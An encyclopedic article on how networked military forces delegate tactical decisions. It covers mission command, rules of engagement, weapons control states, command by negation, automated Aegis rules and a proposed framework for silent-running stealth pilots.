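# Delegating Tactical Decisions in Networked Military Forces

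## What does it mean to delegate a tactical decision in a networked force?

Tactical decisions are the choices military units make when they are in contact with an opponent or about to be, such as where to look, what to treat as hostile, where to move and whether to fire. Armed forces have always spread these choices among many people, because no commander can see or attend to everything. In a networked force, ships, aircraft, ground units, satellites and uncrewed vehicles exchange data directly, so one unit can act on what another has detected. As a result, several people, and increasingly several machines, may be able to make the same choice at the same time. Delegation determines which of them may do so, by giving a subordinate or a machine the authority to make a particular choice within stated limits. The commander stays responsible for the result.

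### A missile below the horizon

Suppose a low-flying anti-ship missile is heading for a warship. The ship's radar cannot detect it yet because the missile is still below the horizon. An early-warning aircraft can detect it with a radar that looks down from high altitude. A crewed fighter and an armed uncrewed aircraft are on patrol nearby. The ship also carries interceptors that can reach beyond its horizon if another platform supplies the target's position.

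In 2016 the US Navy showed that it could hit a target using data from a remote sensor. On 12 September, at the White Sands range, an F-35 fighter found a cruise missile target with its own sensors and sent the data to Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers. Aegis then launched the interceptor that hit the target, according to *F-35, SM-6 Participate in Navy Cruise Missile Defense Test*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Ten days later the cruiser USS Princeton used data from a remote airborne sensor to destroy a target over the horizon. The U.S. Navy, in *Navy Conducts Longest Range AAW Intercept from USS Princeton* (2016), counted it as the tenth consecutive live-fire success for this kind of shot. The interceptor in both tests carries its own radar seeker, so it can chase targets that the launching ship's radar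 cannot reach, as CSIS's *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6)* explains. Both tests showed that the data could be sent and the missile could hit, but they took place on ranges against known targets, so nobody had to work out whether a contact was hostile.

Shooting at an unidentified radar contact at sea looks like one decision, but it involves at least six choices. Somebody has to choose where the radar points, since time spent on one sector is unavailable for others. Somebody has to choose which echoes count as contacts and which contacts go into the shared picture, the common set of tracks and reports that all connected units see. Somebody with identification authority has to declare the contact friendly, neutral or hostile. Somebody has to choose which unit responds, given that a fighter would have to leave its station and a ship would use up an interceptor it might need later. Somebody with engagement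 authority has to order or permit the shot. Finally, somebody has to decide when to stop, for instance if the contact turns out to be a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

The table shows only what each kind of holder could take on as a matter of engineering, not whether anyone should let it do so.

| Choice | Radar and its software | Crewed platform | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
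| Where to point the radar | Can schedule its own beams inside a given sector | The crew picks the sector | Can steer its own sensors |
| What to report | Can discard weak echoes and pass on the rest | The crew can add, correct or hold back a track | Can filter and send what it detects |
| Whether the contact is hostile | Can attach a provisional label | The crew can declare it, with identification authority | Can apply fixed criteria such as speed, height and a missing friendly signal |
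| Which unit responds | No | The ship or the early-warning crew can assign a unit | Can take the task itself if the rules allow |
| Whether to fire | No | The captain or pilot can, with engagement authority | Can, if someone has given it that authority |
| When to stop | Only by losing or dropping the track | The crew can cease fire or call off a shot | Can break off when a preset condition occurs |

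An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects some of its own actions without further human input. Saying that such a machine "holds" a decision is shorthand for its output taking effect without a person reviewing that particular choice.

A sensor's settings affect which decisions people get to make. A radar looking down at the sea receives echoes from waves, birds and weather as well as from the missile, and its software discards most of them, using a threshold set by an engineer or an operator. If the missile's echo falls below that threshold, no track appears, and neither the ship's captain nor the fighter pilot gets to choose how to respond. Automatic classification goes further, because when a track arrives on three displays labeled "probable hostile", part of the identification decision has been made before anyone looks at it.

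Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, make a similar point about AI agents, which are programs that choose their own steps toward a goal. They argue that an agent that picks which sources to query acquires decision rights, because its selection determines what information the commander has to reason with. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, by contrast, hold that an AI system that merges sensor feeds into a common picture neither recommends nor decides on a course of action. It influences the commander, but so does every piece of information. This seems fair for a system that only adds or arranges information, but it does not cover one that leaves things out, because a contact missing from the picture removes an option. On that reasoning, the right to discard an echo is a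 decision right, and a commander who has never thought about the threshold has delegated that right without knowing.

### Authority and responsibility

The U.S. Army manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) defines *command* as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment, and *control* as the regulation of forces to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent. The admiral exercises command when ruling that protecting this ship is this morning's top priority, while the staff exercise control by keeping the fighter and the uncrewed aircraft out of each other's way. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues quote it, defines control as a kind of authority over part of what a subordinate organisation does. An Australian and an American officer can therefore mean different things by having "control" of a drone.

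A *decision right* is the recognised authority to make a particular choice without asking anyone else. This recognition need not come from rank. Alberts and Hayes (2006), in *Understanding Command and Control*, list law, regulation, practice, role, merit and force of personality as possible grounds. An experienced controller aboard the early-warning aircraft may in practice decide what counts as hostile, even if the formal right belongs to an officer on the ship. A decision right is also distinct from the ability to act. The uncrewed aircraft may be able to shoot the missile down, but it has no right to do so until someone with engagement authority passes some of that authority on to it.

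*Delegation* passes such a right to a subordinate or a machine, within limits that forces record in orders and standing rules. The U.S. Army says commanders "can delegate authority, they cannot delegate responsibility". The subordinate answers to the commander for how they used the authority, and the commander answers to superiors for everything, including the subordinate's mistakes. This arrangement assumes a person at each level. If the uncrewed aircraft fires on a friendly jet, it cannot answer to anyone, so one layer of accountability is missing and the commander's share grows, whatever the law may also require of the people who built the machine or switched it on.

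### Mission command and its history

Most Western forces say they delegate through *mission command*, in which superiors tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to choose how. The "why" goes into the *commander's intent*, a short statement of purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation. For example, a fighter pilot ordered to hold a station until told otherwise has to ask before going after the missile, but one ordered to keep the ship afloat, because tomorrow's landing depends on it, can go after the missile without asking.

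The U.S. Army gives two separate reasons for working this way. The first is that no single person knows enough to make every important decision, because subordinates on the spot often understand the battle better. The second is that combat demands more decisions than one person can keep up with. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, had similarly complained that commanders who intervene constantly take over work that belongs to others and pile up more tasks than they can carry out.

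The method came from the Prussian army, which eventually called it *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". Drawing on Stephan Leistenschneider's research, the historian David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* traces it to a cabinet order of December 1858 that warned superiors against "premature intervention" in their subordinates' work. The U.S. Army traces it to reforms that began about half a century earlier, after Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena, and counts Moltke among the reformers, though he was a small child at the time of the battle. In the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71, relatively young officers did act on their own initiative and sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes. "Normal-tacticians" objected that modern infantry attacks were too complex to leave to individual judgement, and wanted uniform, binding procedures. The Prussian army decided against them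 in its 1888 field manual, but the dispute continued until the drill regulations of 1906.

Two historians found that the German army did not practise the doctrine as its manuals described, but they disagree about which ranks had the freedom to act independently. Boff (2018), in *Don't Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, calls the doctrine a fiction for the army of 1914–1918 at all but the lowest levels. It might have worked for platoon and company commanders, but from the division upward he finds only a few months, beginning in August 1916, that came close to the ideal. Later in the war Erich Ludendorff, who ran the supreme headquarters with Hindenburg, was telling front-line divisions where to place individual anti-tank batteries. Marco Sigg's study of the years from the wars of unification to 1945, as summarised by Stahel, found nearly the reverse, with little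 independent action at the lower tactical levels and senior officers using the principle to go well beyond their orders.

Sigg examined three Second World War divisions and attributed the scarcity of independent action partly to better communications and partly to a habit of leading from the front. German officers had debated this between the wars, and some wrote that radio reduced the need for independence. They had a point, but it weakens only the case for delegating because subordinates know more. A headquarters that sees the missile's track as clearly as the early-warning crew does no longer knows less than the crew, but it still cannot attend to every track at once.

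Hepworth and colleagues report that the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand forces and NATO now all profess to use mission command. *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal resilient force* announced a U.S. Air Force command and control publication written around it. Practice still varies a good deal between countries. It is also not obvious how a method that relies on trust and initiative applies to machines. Hepworth and colleagues asked whether a machine could meet each principle of mission command, and for several they answered "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role and the people around it. An uncrewed aircraft can carry out a task within fixed limits, but giving it a purpose and trusting it to notice when the task no longer serves that purpose is a much larger step.

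### Who decides, who communicates and who knows

Because doctrine is such a poor guide to practice, Alberts and Hayes wanted a way to describe how a force really operates. They complained that official definitions of command and control dwell on the legal distribution of authority and are of little use for analysis. With specialists from NATO and other countries, they developed an alternative that places any arrangement along three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights (who decides what), the patterns of interaction among the actors (who communicates with whom), and the distribution of information (who knows what).

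Applying the scheme to the missile example shows how an arrangement can look complete and still fail. Suppose the ship's captain has engagement authority, the early-warning crew has the track, and the only link between them runs through a relay aircraft. If the relay fails, everyone keeps their formal authority, but the ship is undefended. A planner could address this weakness in advance by giving the early-warning crew the right to order the fighter's shot, by adding a second link, or by sending the track to the fighter as well. Each remedy changes a different dimension and has side effects on the others.

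Alberts and Hayes draw the dimensions as the axes of a cube, but concede that this is a distortion because the axes are not independent. They regard decision rights as the most fundamental, because these shape who talks to whom, and the two together largely determine who ends up with which information. The other dimensions can also affect decision rights. A unit that falls into an ambush reacts first and reports afterwards, and if its reaction departs from the plan, it has altered the allocation of decision rights. A force usually occupies more than one point in the cube, since its intelligence staff may work quite differently from its logisticians, and a crisis may call for a different arrangement than a war. Total centralisation and perfect equality are both rare outside very small groups. Alberts and Hayes had earlier identified at least six successful twentieth-century approaches, all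 some distance from either extreme.

Richard and colleagues argue that AI agents move a force along all of these dimensions at once, often without anyone having decided that it should move. They cite a current American example, the "Agent Network" that the Department of War launched in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. On that description, the commander still chooses among the options, but the agents strongly influence which options the commander has.

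### Connecting the services

The missile episode involves ships and aircraft, and a real one might also depend on satellites and the security of the data links. Military writers call an operation *multi-domain* when it combines action in several of five settings: land, air, sea, space and cyberspace. NATO wants its forces to synchronise their actions across all five. The American effort to build the necessary connections is called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2. It aims to link the sensors, communications and weapons of all the services so that commanders can "sense", "make sense" and "act" with any of them.

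In *Mission (Command) Complete*, McGiffin (2024) uses a tank to explain the change. Every engagement needs something to sense the threat, something to pass the information on, something to process it, someone to decide, and a weapon. A tank has all of these inside one hull, and its commander clearly makes the decision. JADC2 would spread the same functions over many platforms, so that one unit finds the threat and a better-placed unit deals with it. The missile scenario requires this arrangement, but it is then no longer obvious who decides.

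JADC2 is more a collection of programmes than a single system. When McGiffin wrote, the Air Force had its Advanced Battle Management System, the Army had Project Convergence and the Navy had Project Overmatch. A joint team coordinated them, but each reported to its own service, and McGiffin saw a substantial risk that their networks would be only partly compatible. F-35s and Army ground units, for example, could share data only through intermediate relays.

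Writers also disagree about how such a network would affect delegation. McGiffin expects AI to shorten the delay between sensing and deciding without requiring commanders to delegate more authority, and concludes that mission command will need to change. This assumes that the network's links keep working. In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026), a US Air Force major, starts from the premise that adversaries have organised themselves to disrupt the information and communications American commanders rely on. If they succeed while the missile is in the air, the early-warning crew, the fighter pilot and the uncrewed aircraft will have to respond to the missile with the decision rights they already hold.

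## How is a delegation written down, limited and taken back?

The early-warning crew, the fighter pilot and the ship's captain hold their decision rights because somebody wrote those rights down before the missile appeared. A crew on watch works under several documents at once, including standing rules from the capital, an air-defence plan for the region, a daily tasking order and any later signals from the admiral. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the American services, advise commanders to read permissions and restrictions together, as the "left and right limits" of their freedom of action, and then to check their superiors' intent, because what a unit can do may differ from what it should do. The United States publishes much of this doctrine, so the American versions are the easiest to examine.

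### Rules of engagement

*Rules of engagement* are directives that set out when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue fighting. In the United States, the defence secretary approves a standing set, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues it. Commanders at every level then write their own rules for the mission, which must comply with their superiors' rules and the law of armed conflict. A commander who needs wider permission asks the secretary for it through the Chairman. The rules can be quite specific. *JP 3-01*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on air and missile threats, gives the example of a rule against firing air-to-air weapons at targets beyond visual range or across an international border.

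These rules usually stay in force until the issuing authority or a higher one changes them, often when an operation enters a new phase. A commander withdraws a permission by sending out a numbered change.

Self-defence is the exception, because unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units and other American forces nearby against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The ship's captain therefore needs nobody's permission to shoot at a missile that is plainly attacking, as long as the response is proportionate. The decision is harder when a contact is 200 kilometres away and has not yet done anything hostile.

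In a coalition, some governments attach conditions to what their forces may do. If coalition rules appear to conflict with the American right of self-defence, US units refer the problem up their own chain of command and follow the US rules until they get an answer. Two ships sailing side by side may therefore have different permissions for the same contact.

### Identifying, committing and engaging

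American air defence has a step between declaring a contact hostile and shooting at it. *Commit authority* is the right to prepare an engagement, for example by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile battery to track the target, but not to fire. Even when one officer holds both commit and engagement authority, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the decision to fire as separate.

In an overseas theatre, all of these rights start with the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation. That officer normally delegates them to an area air defence commander, who may delegate them further to regional and sector commanders and, in some cases, to weapon crews. Each right can be delegated separately. For example, a joint force commander who worries that a subordinate might widen the war by accident can keep engagement authority but let sector controllers send up fighters on their own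 judgement.

Engagement authority can also vary with the type of target. In the Joint Chiefs' example, the smallest short-range units may fire at cruise missiles and uncrewed aircraft, larger missile batteries may fire at ballistic missiles, and the decision to fire at enemy aircraft normally stays with the sector commander or higher. Who may fire therefore depends on how the early-warning crew identifies a contact. A battery can respond at once if the crew calls the contact a cruise missile, but has to ask permission if the crew calls it an aircraft.

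A superior takes engagement authority back by announcing that it is now held at a higher level. This works only once every ship and battery has received the announcement, and the Joint Chiefs want air-defence headquarters to have a watch officer available around the clock to pass changes in firing orders and rules to the units. There are quicker orders for a single target. "Cease fire" stops further shots but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires crews to try to stop the missiles in flight.

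### Weapons free, tight and hold

A *weapons control state* specifies how sure crews must be about a contact before they fire. The area's air defence commander sets it within the rules of engagement, and it lasts until that commander changes it. Navies often call the "hold" state "safe".

| State | Contact identified as hostile | Unidentified contact | Contact attacking the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
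| Weapons free | May fire | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight | May fire | May not fire | May fire |
| Weapons hold | Only on a formal order | Only on a formal order | May fire |

Weapons free and weapons tight risk different errors when a contact is unidentified. Under weapons tight, an unidentified enemy gets through, while under weapons free a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder may be shot down. Weapons tight also gives the officer with identification authority far more power, because declaring a target hostile releases the weapons.

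That word can rest on weaker evidence than it suggests. *Positive identification* uses a transponder reply, a visual sighting or the aircraft's physical signature. *Procedural identification* relies on behaviour. A contact that keeps to the agreed corridor, height and times counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile. The Joint Chiefs accept that in a mass raid, a commander may have to rely on procedural identification, the weaker method, and risk hitting friendly aircraft so that fewer attackers get through.

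Commanders also limit weapons by place. A *weapon engagement zone* is a block of airspace in which the crews of one kind of weapon are normally responsible for dealing with threats, so missile crews take one block and fighter pilots another. At sea, the missile zone usually moves with the ship it protects, such as an aircraft carrier.

### When silence means no, and when it means yes

A crew may have to ask before firing even when the contact is hostile and inside its zone and the weapons state allows it to fire. Under *positive control*, it must request permission for each track and may not fire if it gets no answer. The Joint Chiefs call this centralised control in air defence, and use "positive control" to mean tracking and directing aircraft by radar and radio. They recommend centralised control to reduce the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. Under decentralised control, which they regard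 as normal, headquarters monitors the units and steps in only to prevent a mistake or to stop two units from shooting at the same target.

The main argument against asking a superior for permission to fire is the time it takes. A missile that appears over the horizon 27 kilometres from the ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in ninety seconds. In that time the crew would have to report, the superior would have to understand the report and reply, and the interceptor would have to reach the missile.

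The US Navy organises its forces around the opposite default, *command by negation*, in which the subordinate acts without delay and reports, and the superior intervenes only to forbid. NATO navies call it "command by veto". *JP 3-32*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on maritime operations, attributes the practice to the dispersed nature of war at sea, which requires an admiral to plan responses in advance and delegate whole areas of the fight.

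Under *composite warfare*, the officer in tactical command gives each kind of fighting to a separate *warfare commander*. The officer in tactical command is usually the senior officer present or someone that officer has chosen. One warfare commander runs air and missile defence, another hunts submarines, a third fights surface ships, and others may handle strikes on land or information operations. The officer in tactical command may place a composite warfare commander above the warfare commanders to run the defence of the force, and generally keeps close control of attacks on targets ashore. Officers called coordinators manage shared resources such as helicopters. They can carry out a warfare commander's requests but may not start action on their own.

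This structure divides authority by function, not by ship. The air and missile defence commander can use a destroyer's interceptors while the antisubmarine commander uses its sonar, but only one commander may direct where the destroyer goes, since it cannot be in two places at once. The officer in tactical command can set up as much or as little of this structure as the threat requires. A veto stops one action but leaves the delegation in place, so the officer has to reassign the function to withdraw the delegation.

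For slower decisions, captains can use command by negation in writing. They announce what they are about to do "unless otherwise directed" (UNODIR in naval messages) and do it if no objection arrives. A superior has time to object to a message about moving the fighter to a new station, but with ninety seconds to impact may learn of the interceptor only after it has left the ship. In a fast engagement, command by negation therefore amounts to full delegation, even though the superior keeps the formal right to object.

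The two defaults also fail differently when a link goes down. Under positive control, the crew cannot get permission to fire, so the missile may hit the ship. Under command by negation, the crew fires anyway, and headquarters cannot warn them if the contact is a friendly jet.

*Pre-planned responses* avoid some of this because the commander approves a trigger and a reaction in advance. The crews rehearse the reaction and, when the trigger occurs, act without asking permission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider this especially important against ballistic missiles, because time is short. They also want air-defence plans to state the conditions for "automatic permissions" and for moving a function from one headquarters to another. Such a permission ends when its conditions no longer hold or when a new plan replaces it. The weakness is that the planner has to guess the trigger correctly.

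### What the Air Force distributes

The US Air Force was slower to decentralise control. For decades it followed "centralised control, decentralised execution", in which a central headquarters planned and allocated the flying and the aircrews carried it out. In the foreword to *The Command or Control Dilemma* (Roman, 1997), Major General D. Bruce Smith noted that Air Force doctrine, unlike that of the other services, did not permit decentralised control. He cited General Merrill McPeak's complaint about a planning cycle that took three days.

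The wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya barely tested this system, because nobody seriously attacked American communications. Hostage and Broadwell (2014), in *Resilient Command and Control*, argued that a capable enemy would, and called for "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". The service adopted this formula when it rewrote its basic doctrine in 2021, as DVIDS, the American military's media service, reported at the time. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an airpower think tank, thinks the new wording eases an old tension, because separating command from control lets one commander concentrate scarce aircraft where they matter without having to run everything.

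Under the U.S. Air Force's current doctrine, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), *centralised command* keeps one air commander responsible for all the air forces in the theatre. *Distributed control* means that this commander gives specified authorities to subordinate commanders, who plan, prepare, carry out and assess their own operations. *Decentralised execution* lets the people flying the mission adapt their tasks, using the air commander's authority. These people include the leader of a large strike formation, who is called the "mission commander" but has no command over the units taking part.

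The Air Force describes distributed control as giving authority to subordinate commanders so that they can conduct command and control. By this description, an early-warning crew that steers fighters toward a target has not received distributed control, because it is managing the battle on someone else's authority. A machine could not receive it either, because it is not a commander.

The meaning of distributed control has changed since 2014, when Hostage and Broadwell applied the term to flight leads who switch to another target. The Air Force now calls this decentralised execution. Hostage and Broadwell also insisted that distributed control never transfers command authority, but under the 2025 publication the air commander distributes the "necessary portions" of that authority. Officers trained on different texts could therefore read the same order differently.

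The Air Force recommends *conditions-based authorities*, which commanders write into approved plans, often for a limited time. It warns that subordinates with too little authority may overstep their limits, and that those with too much may act without coordination. For now, it still prefers to run air operations from the theatre headquarters and distributes control only under certain conditions.

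In a footnote to the same publication, the Air Force acknowledges that there are "no pre-existing mechanisms" to prevent people from misreading a delegation. It recommends several, including regular reviews, confirmation that a unit has received its orders, and *back-briefs*, in which subordinates explain to the commander what they think they have been told to do. These are sensible habits, but it is odd for a service to adopt a doctrine of distributed authority before settling how to check that people know what authority they have.

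### When the link fails

A headquarters cannot delegate authority to subordinates after losing contact with them, so it must do so in advance. Hostage and Broadwell distinguish two ways to pass control down. In an explicit transfer, the air commander hands control of a quiet sector to a subordinate headquarters, perhaps to save bandwidth or to free staff for heavier fighting elsewhere. In an implicit transfer, nobody sends a message. An early-warning aircraft or ground control centre that has been cut off for a preset time takes over some of the central headquarters' work, following rules its personnel have practised.

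The isolated unit may do more the longer it is out of contact. For minutes or hours, it carries on with the current tasking order. After about a day, it can begin a series of prewritten orders. If the isolation lasts for days or weeks, scattered fighters, bombers and tankers might combine under one of the local commanders. The original chain of command remains in place throughout, and headquarters takes back control once it regains contact or reopens elsewhere. Galey wants planners to define these conditions for passing control when they design an operation, rather than leave them to be settled in an emergency. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* calls for training airmen to carry out missions while cut off from higher decision-makers.

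In ground-based air defence, when a firing unit loses voice, data link and text chat with its headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility for engagements, under the rules of engagement, weapons control state and orders already in force. The Joint Chiefs call this mode "autonomous operations", where "autonomous" describes a crew on its own, not a machine.

Each rule depends on the unit knowing that it is cut off. A jammer may block the headquarters' transmissions while the unit's reports still get out, so that each believes it is in charge. A timer helps only if both sides start it at the same moment. A unit that is cut off also cannot be told that its permission has ended, so any permission that should not outlast the link needs a written expiry time from the start.

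### Setting the same limits in a machine

Aegis crews enter some of these limits into the combat system as *doctrine statements*, which are if-then rules. The "if" part lists conditions a track must meet, such as its speed, height, heading, distance, area and identity. The "then" part sets the response, which may be to attach an identity, alert an operator, prepare an engagement or launch. An invented rule might be, "If a track has no friendly identity, is within 40 kilometres, flies below 100 metres at more than 250 metres a second, and is on course to pass within two kilometres of the ship, engage it."

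The crew prepares statements in advance and activates the ones it needs on the captain's authority. In semi-automatic operation, the system prepares the shot and an operator must approve it, which is positive control with a machine in the subordinate's role. In the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that fits a statement unless somebody stops it, which is command by negation. A statement stays in force until the crew deactivates it. In an emergency, the crew can order the system to hold fire or turn a key that breaks the firing circuit.

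Some of these settings come from headquarters well above the ship. Aegis, Patriot batteries and aircraft carriers can all perform automatic identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want planners to work out the parameters for it and the joint force commander to approve them along with the rules of engagement. They value the speed and the lighter workload, but warn that automatic identification can lead to attacks on friends or civilians and can also protect an enemy by mistake. The invented statement could produce both kinds of error. A friendly jet with a dead transponder, diving toward the ship, could meet every condition, while a missile flying at 245 metres a second would meet all but one and be left alone.

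An uncrewed aircraft needs limits on where and when it may act as well as on what it may attack. Its operators can load a boundary that it must not cross and a time after which it may no longer attack, and they can set up a recall signal. US policy on autonomous weapons expects a system to keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or request further instructions. A crew that loses its link gains authority, whereas many uncrewed aircraft that lose theirs fly a preset route home. Designers could make the armed aircraft near the ship carry on instead, but then a recall signal could not reach it, and only the boundary and the time limit would still constrain it.

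Much of an order written for people has no equivalent in such settings. The right of self-defence belongs to unit commanders, and an uncrewed aircraft has none aboard. "Hostile intent" is a judgement about what somebody means to do, so an engineer has to replace it with things a sensor can measure, such as speed and heading. A frightened airliner crew may fly at the same speed and heading as an attacker. A doctrine statement also leaves out the commander's intent, so the system would keep applying the same conditions even after the purpose behind the order had changed. A language model could read the whole order, including its purpose, and restate it fluently in a back-brief, but this would be weaker evidence of how it would act than a back-brief from an officer whose conduct the commander has watched for months.

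## How do commanders choose which decisions to delegate?

A commander has to choose which decisions to delegate before anyone can write the delegation into orders or load it into a combat system. Law or policy reserves some decisions for particular people, but the admiral can delegate most of those in the missile scenario. The admiral could let the early-warning crew declare the contact hostile, send the fighter after it and call for the ship's interceptor, or could require the crew to ask before doing any of these.

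General management advice is of limited help to commanders. Herbert Simon's *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) compared the management principles of its day to proverbs, in which "look before you leap" is contradicted by "he who hesitates is lost". Experts wanted managers to have few direct subordinates, so that they could supervise them properly, but also wanted few levels of hierarchy, so that business moved quickly. A large organisation cannot have both. If each officer has only a few subordinates, a question between two distant units has to climb several levels to reach a shared superior, and the answer has to come back down as an order. Giving each officer more subordinates reduces the number of levels but weakens supervision.

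"Push decisions down to the lowest level" and "keep a grip on what matters" are both sensible advice, but an admiral could cite either one to justify whatever arrangement the fleet already has.

### Reasons to hand decisions down and reasons to keep them

Simon's own reasons for delegating are more useful, because a commander can check them against a particular case. *5th generation fighter aircraft and future command and control* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2020) summarises three. The first two are that delegation saves the superior time in making and discussing the decision, and that subordinates may know the facts better. Both resemble the U.S. Army's case for mission command. The third is that subordinates may be the best people to coordinate their own work, which they can do directly if they have the authority. All three could apply to the missile. The admiral may be busy with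 a submarine, the early-warning crew sees the track first, and the crew can talk to the fighter pilot without going through the flagship.

In *Administrative Behavior* (first published in 1947), Simon also gave three reasons for moving decisions up the hierarchy. The first is expertise, because an organisation can send decisions that need a particular skill to the people who have it. The second is responsibility, because superiors can hold subordinates to policies set above them. The third is coordination, which he illustrated with ten people building a boat. If each follows their own plan, the boat will probably not be very seaworthy, and they would do better to all follow a mediocre design.

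Coordination can be a reason to delegate a decision or to centralise it. An early-warning crew and a fighter pilot can arrange an interception between themselves. But if two ships and a fighter each decide independently to attack the same missile, they may use three interceptors on it and have too few for the next. The choice depends largely on whether everyone the decision affects can take part in the conversation.

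The economists Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, which models a company whose division managers know their own local conditions, can misreport them, and pursue their own interests. As the need for coordination grows, the managers communicate better with each other and worse with headquarters. A manager who expects headquarters to impose a compromise has a reason to exaggerate. Decentralisation can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important. The effect should be weaker in a fleet, since officers under one commander presumably share more of a common purpose than company divisions do, but squadrons that compete for the same tanker aircraft have some of the same incentives.

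A commander who keeps too many decisions may lose control of them. In the model in Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority*, an overloaded superior has no time to learn about each proposal and approves it for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has the real authority, although the superior keeps the formal authority. An admiral who insisted on approving every shot during a mass raid could easily end up approving whatever the crews proposed. The crews would in effect make the decisions, but waiting for approval would slow them down, and the record would attribute the decisions to the admiral.

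### A framework for pilots who fly in silence

In his reasons for delegating, Simon assumes that the superior and the subordinate can talk, and that the only drawback of talking is the time it takes. Stensrud and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment noticed that this does not hold for stealth fighters such as the F-35, because a pilot who transmits may reveal the aircraft's position. On a *silent running* mission, the aircraft follows a planned track or corridor with as little radio traffic as possible. Headquarters also stays quiet, apart from emergencies, requests from the aircraft and transmissions scheduled in advance. A commander who wants stealth must therefore give up most opportunities to ask questions or issue new instructions.

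A commander could try three ways around this problem. The first is to speak directly to the aircraft and bypass the intermediate headquarters, but this is impossible under radio silence. The second is to move to the nearest headquarters with a small staff, but the commander might still be too slow or out of contact. The third is to let the pilot act within standing orders, which preserves the military effect but gives up direct control. The pilot may have excellent sensors, but probably has a poor understanding of the political situation, which can change by the minute.

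Stensrud and colleagues propose four criteria to help commanders choose which decisions to delegate: effectiveness, the demands of the situation, achieving strategic objectives, and trust. They turn the first three into yes-or-no questions.

| Criterion | Question for the commander | A "yes" favours |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Will there be too little time to communicate when the final decision is due? | Delegating |
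| Effectiveness | Are there so many decisions that they could overburden the commander? | Delegating |
| Effectiveness | Is the subordinate more aware of the situation than the superior? | Delegating |
| Effectiveness | Does the mission require silent flight? | Delegating |
| Effectiveness | Does the aircraft need to be free to coordinate with other units? | Delegating |
| Situation | Is the situation dynamic and changing? | Delegating, so that whoever has the best resources can use them |
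| Strategic objectives | Would delegating raise the risk of escalation? | Keeping the decision |
| Trust | None, because the researchers leave trust out of the formal framework | – |

The questions on time, awareness and coordination follow Simon closely, while the one on silent flight is new. Six of the seven favour delegation, so a commander who only counted the answers would delegate in almost every case, including some where escalation would be disastrous. The commander has to decide how much each answer matters, a problem Stensrud and colleagues list as unresolved. The questions on coordination and silent flight also conflict, because a pilot flying in silence can coordinate with other units only through arrangements made before take-off.

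The framework includes a procedure for handing over the decision. On an ordinary mission, a *tactical controller*, who directs the aircraft from elsewhere, makes the final "go" or "no-go" call and later decides whether to call the mission off. On a silent mission, the pilot takes over in these steps:

1. The controllers approve a checklist in advance. It typically contains the rules of engagement, any special restrictions and the criteria for going ahead.
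2. The tactical controller decides, under approved rules, whether the aircraft may go silent, and informs the pilot.
3. The pilot now holds the go/no-go decision and works through the checklist.
4. If the situation meets every item, the pilot carries out the mission. If it meets only some, the pilot may wait in the area in the hope of getting better intelligence.

A silent mission can end early in three ways. The pilot may receive a recall, or the checklist may fail, perhaps because time has run out or the intelligence is too thin. In both cases, the pilot leaves the silent area and returns to normal control, ready for another task. The mission may also reach a critical time limit, in which case the pilot must fly home without taking another task. The recall is the least dependable because it needs a working link, so any condition that must stop the mission belongs in the checklist or the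 time limit.

The researchers also allow a *priority override*, in which the pilot takes over and goes silent without waiting for the controller's approval. The controllers still have what Stensrud and colleagues call implicit control, because they approved the checklist that the pilot must satisfy. But the override lets the pilot decide when to take authority, so the checklist's wording matters much more.

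The framework is a proposal that has not been tested in the field. Stensrud and colleagues call for experiments comparing how quickly and accurately groups make decisions with and without it, and for expert panels to judge the strategic results. They expect it to need changes when more units are involved, and warn that the situation may shift abruptly after the handover. The general research on delegation they cite is divided. Some studies support delegating complex tasks, while others support delegating simple ones, as does Norwegian air doctrine.

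### Tight information, loose decisions

Galey proposes that commanders throughout an air force separate information from permission, and he bases his argument on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of *coupling*. In a tightly coupled system, events follow each other quickly, each step depends on the one before, and there is little slack, so a small disruption can spread. A loosely coupled system has more room for delay and local adaptation. Galey thinks commanders should couple information tightly, so that every unit shares the same picture and understanding of the commander's intent, and couple decisions as loosely as the risk allows. This would go further than the Air Force's distributed control usually has.

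By that reasoning, positive control is fragile, because a jammed link or an exhausted duty officer at one headquarters can stop every shot. Galey adds that better networks weaken the argument for central decisions, since subordinates can now see what headquarters sees. Senior officers have often drawn the opposite conclusion, and he blames them for confusing being able to observe with having to decide. Colonel Mark Boone similarly complained in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021) that colonels were making decisions that belonged to captains. He wanted battalions, companies and sometimes even squads to approve the use of weapons. Boone argued from experience of two decades of counter-insurgency and gave no figures for how much time the extra approvals took.

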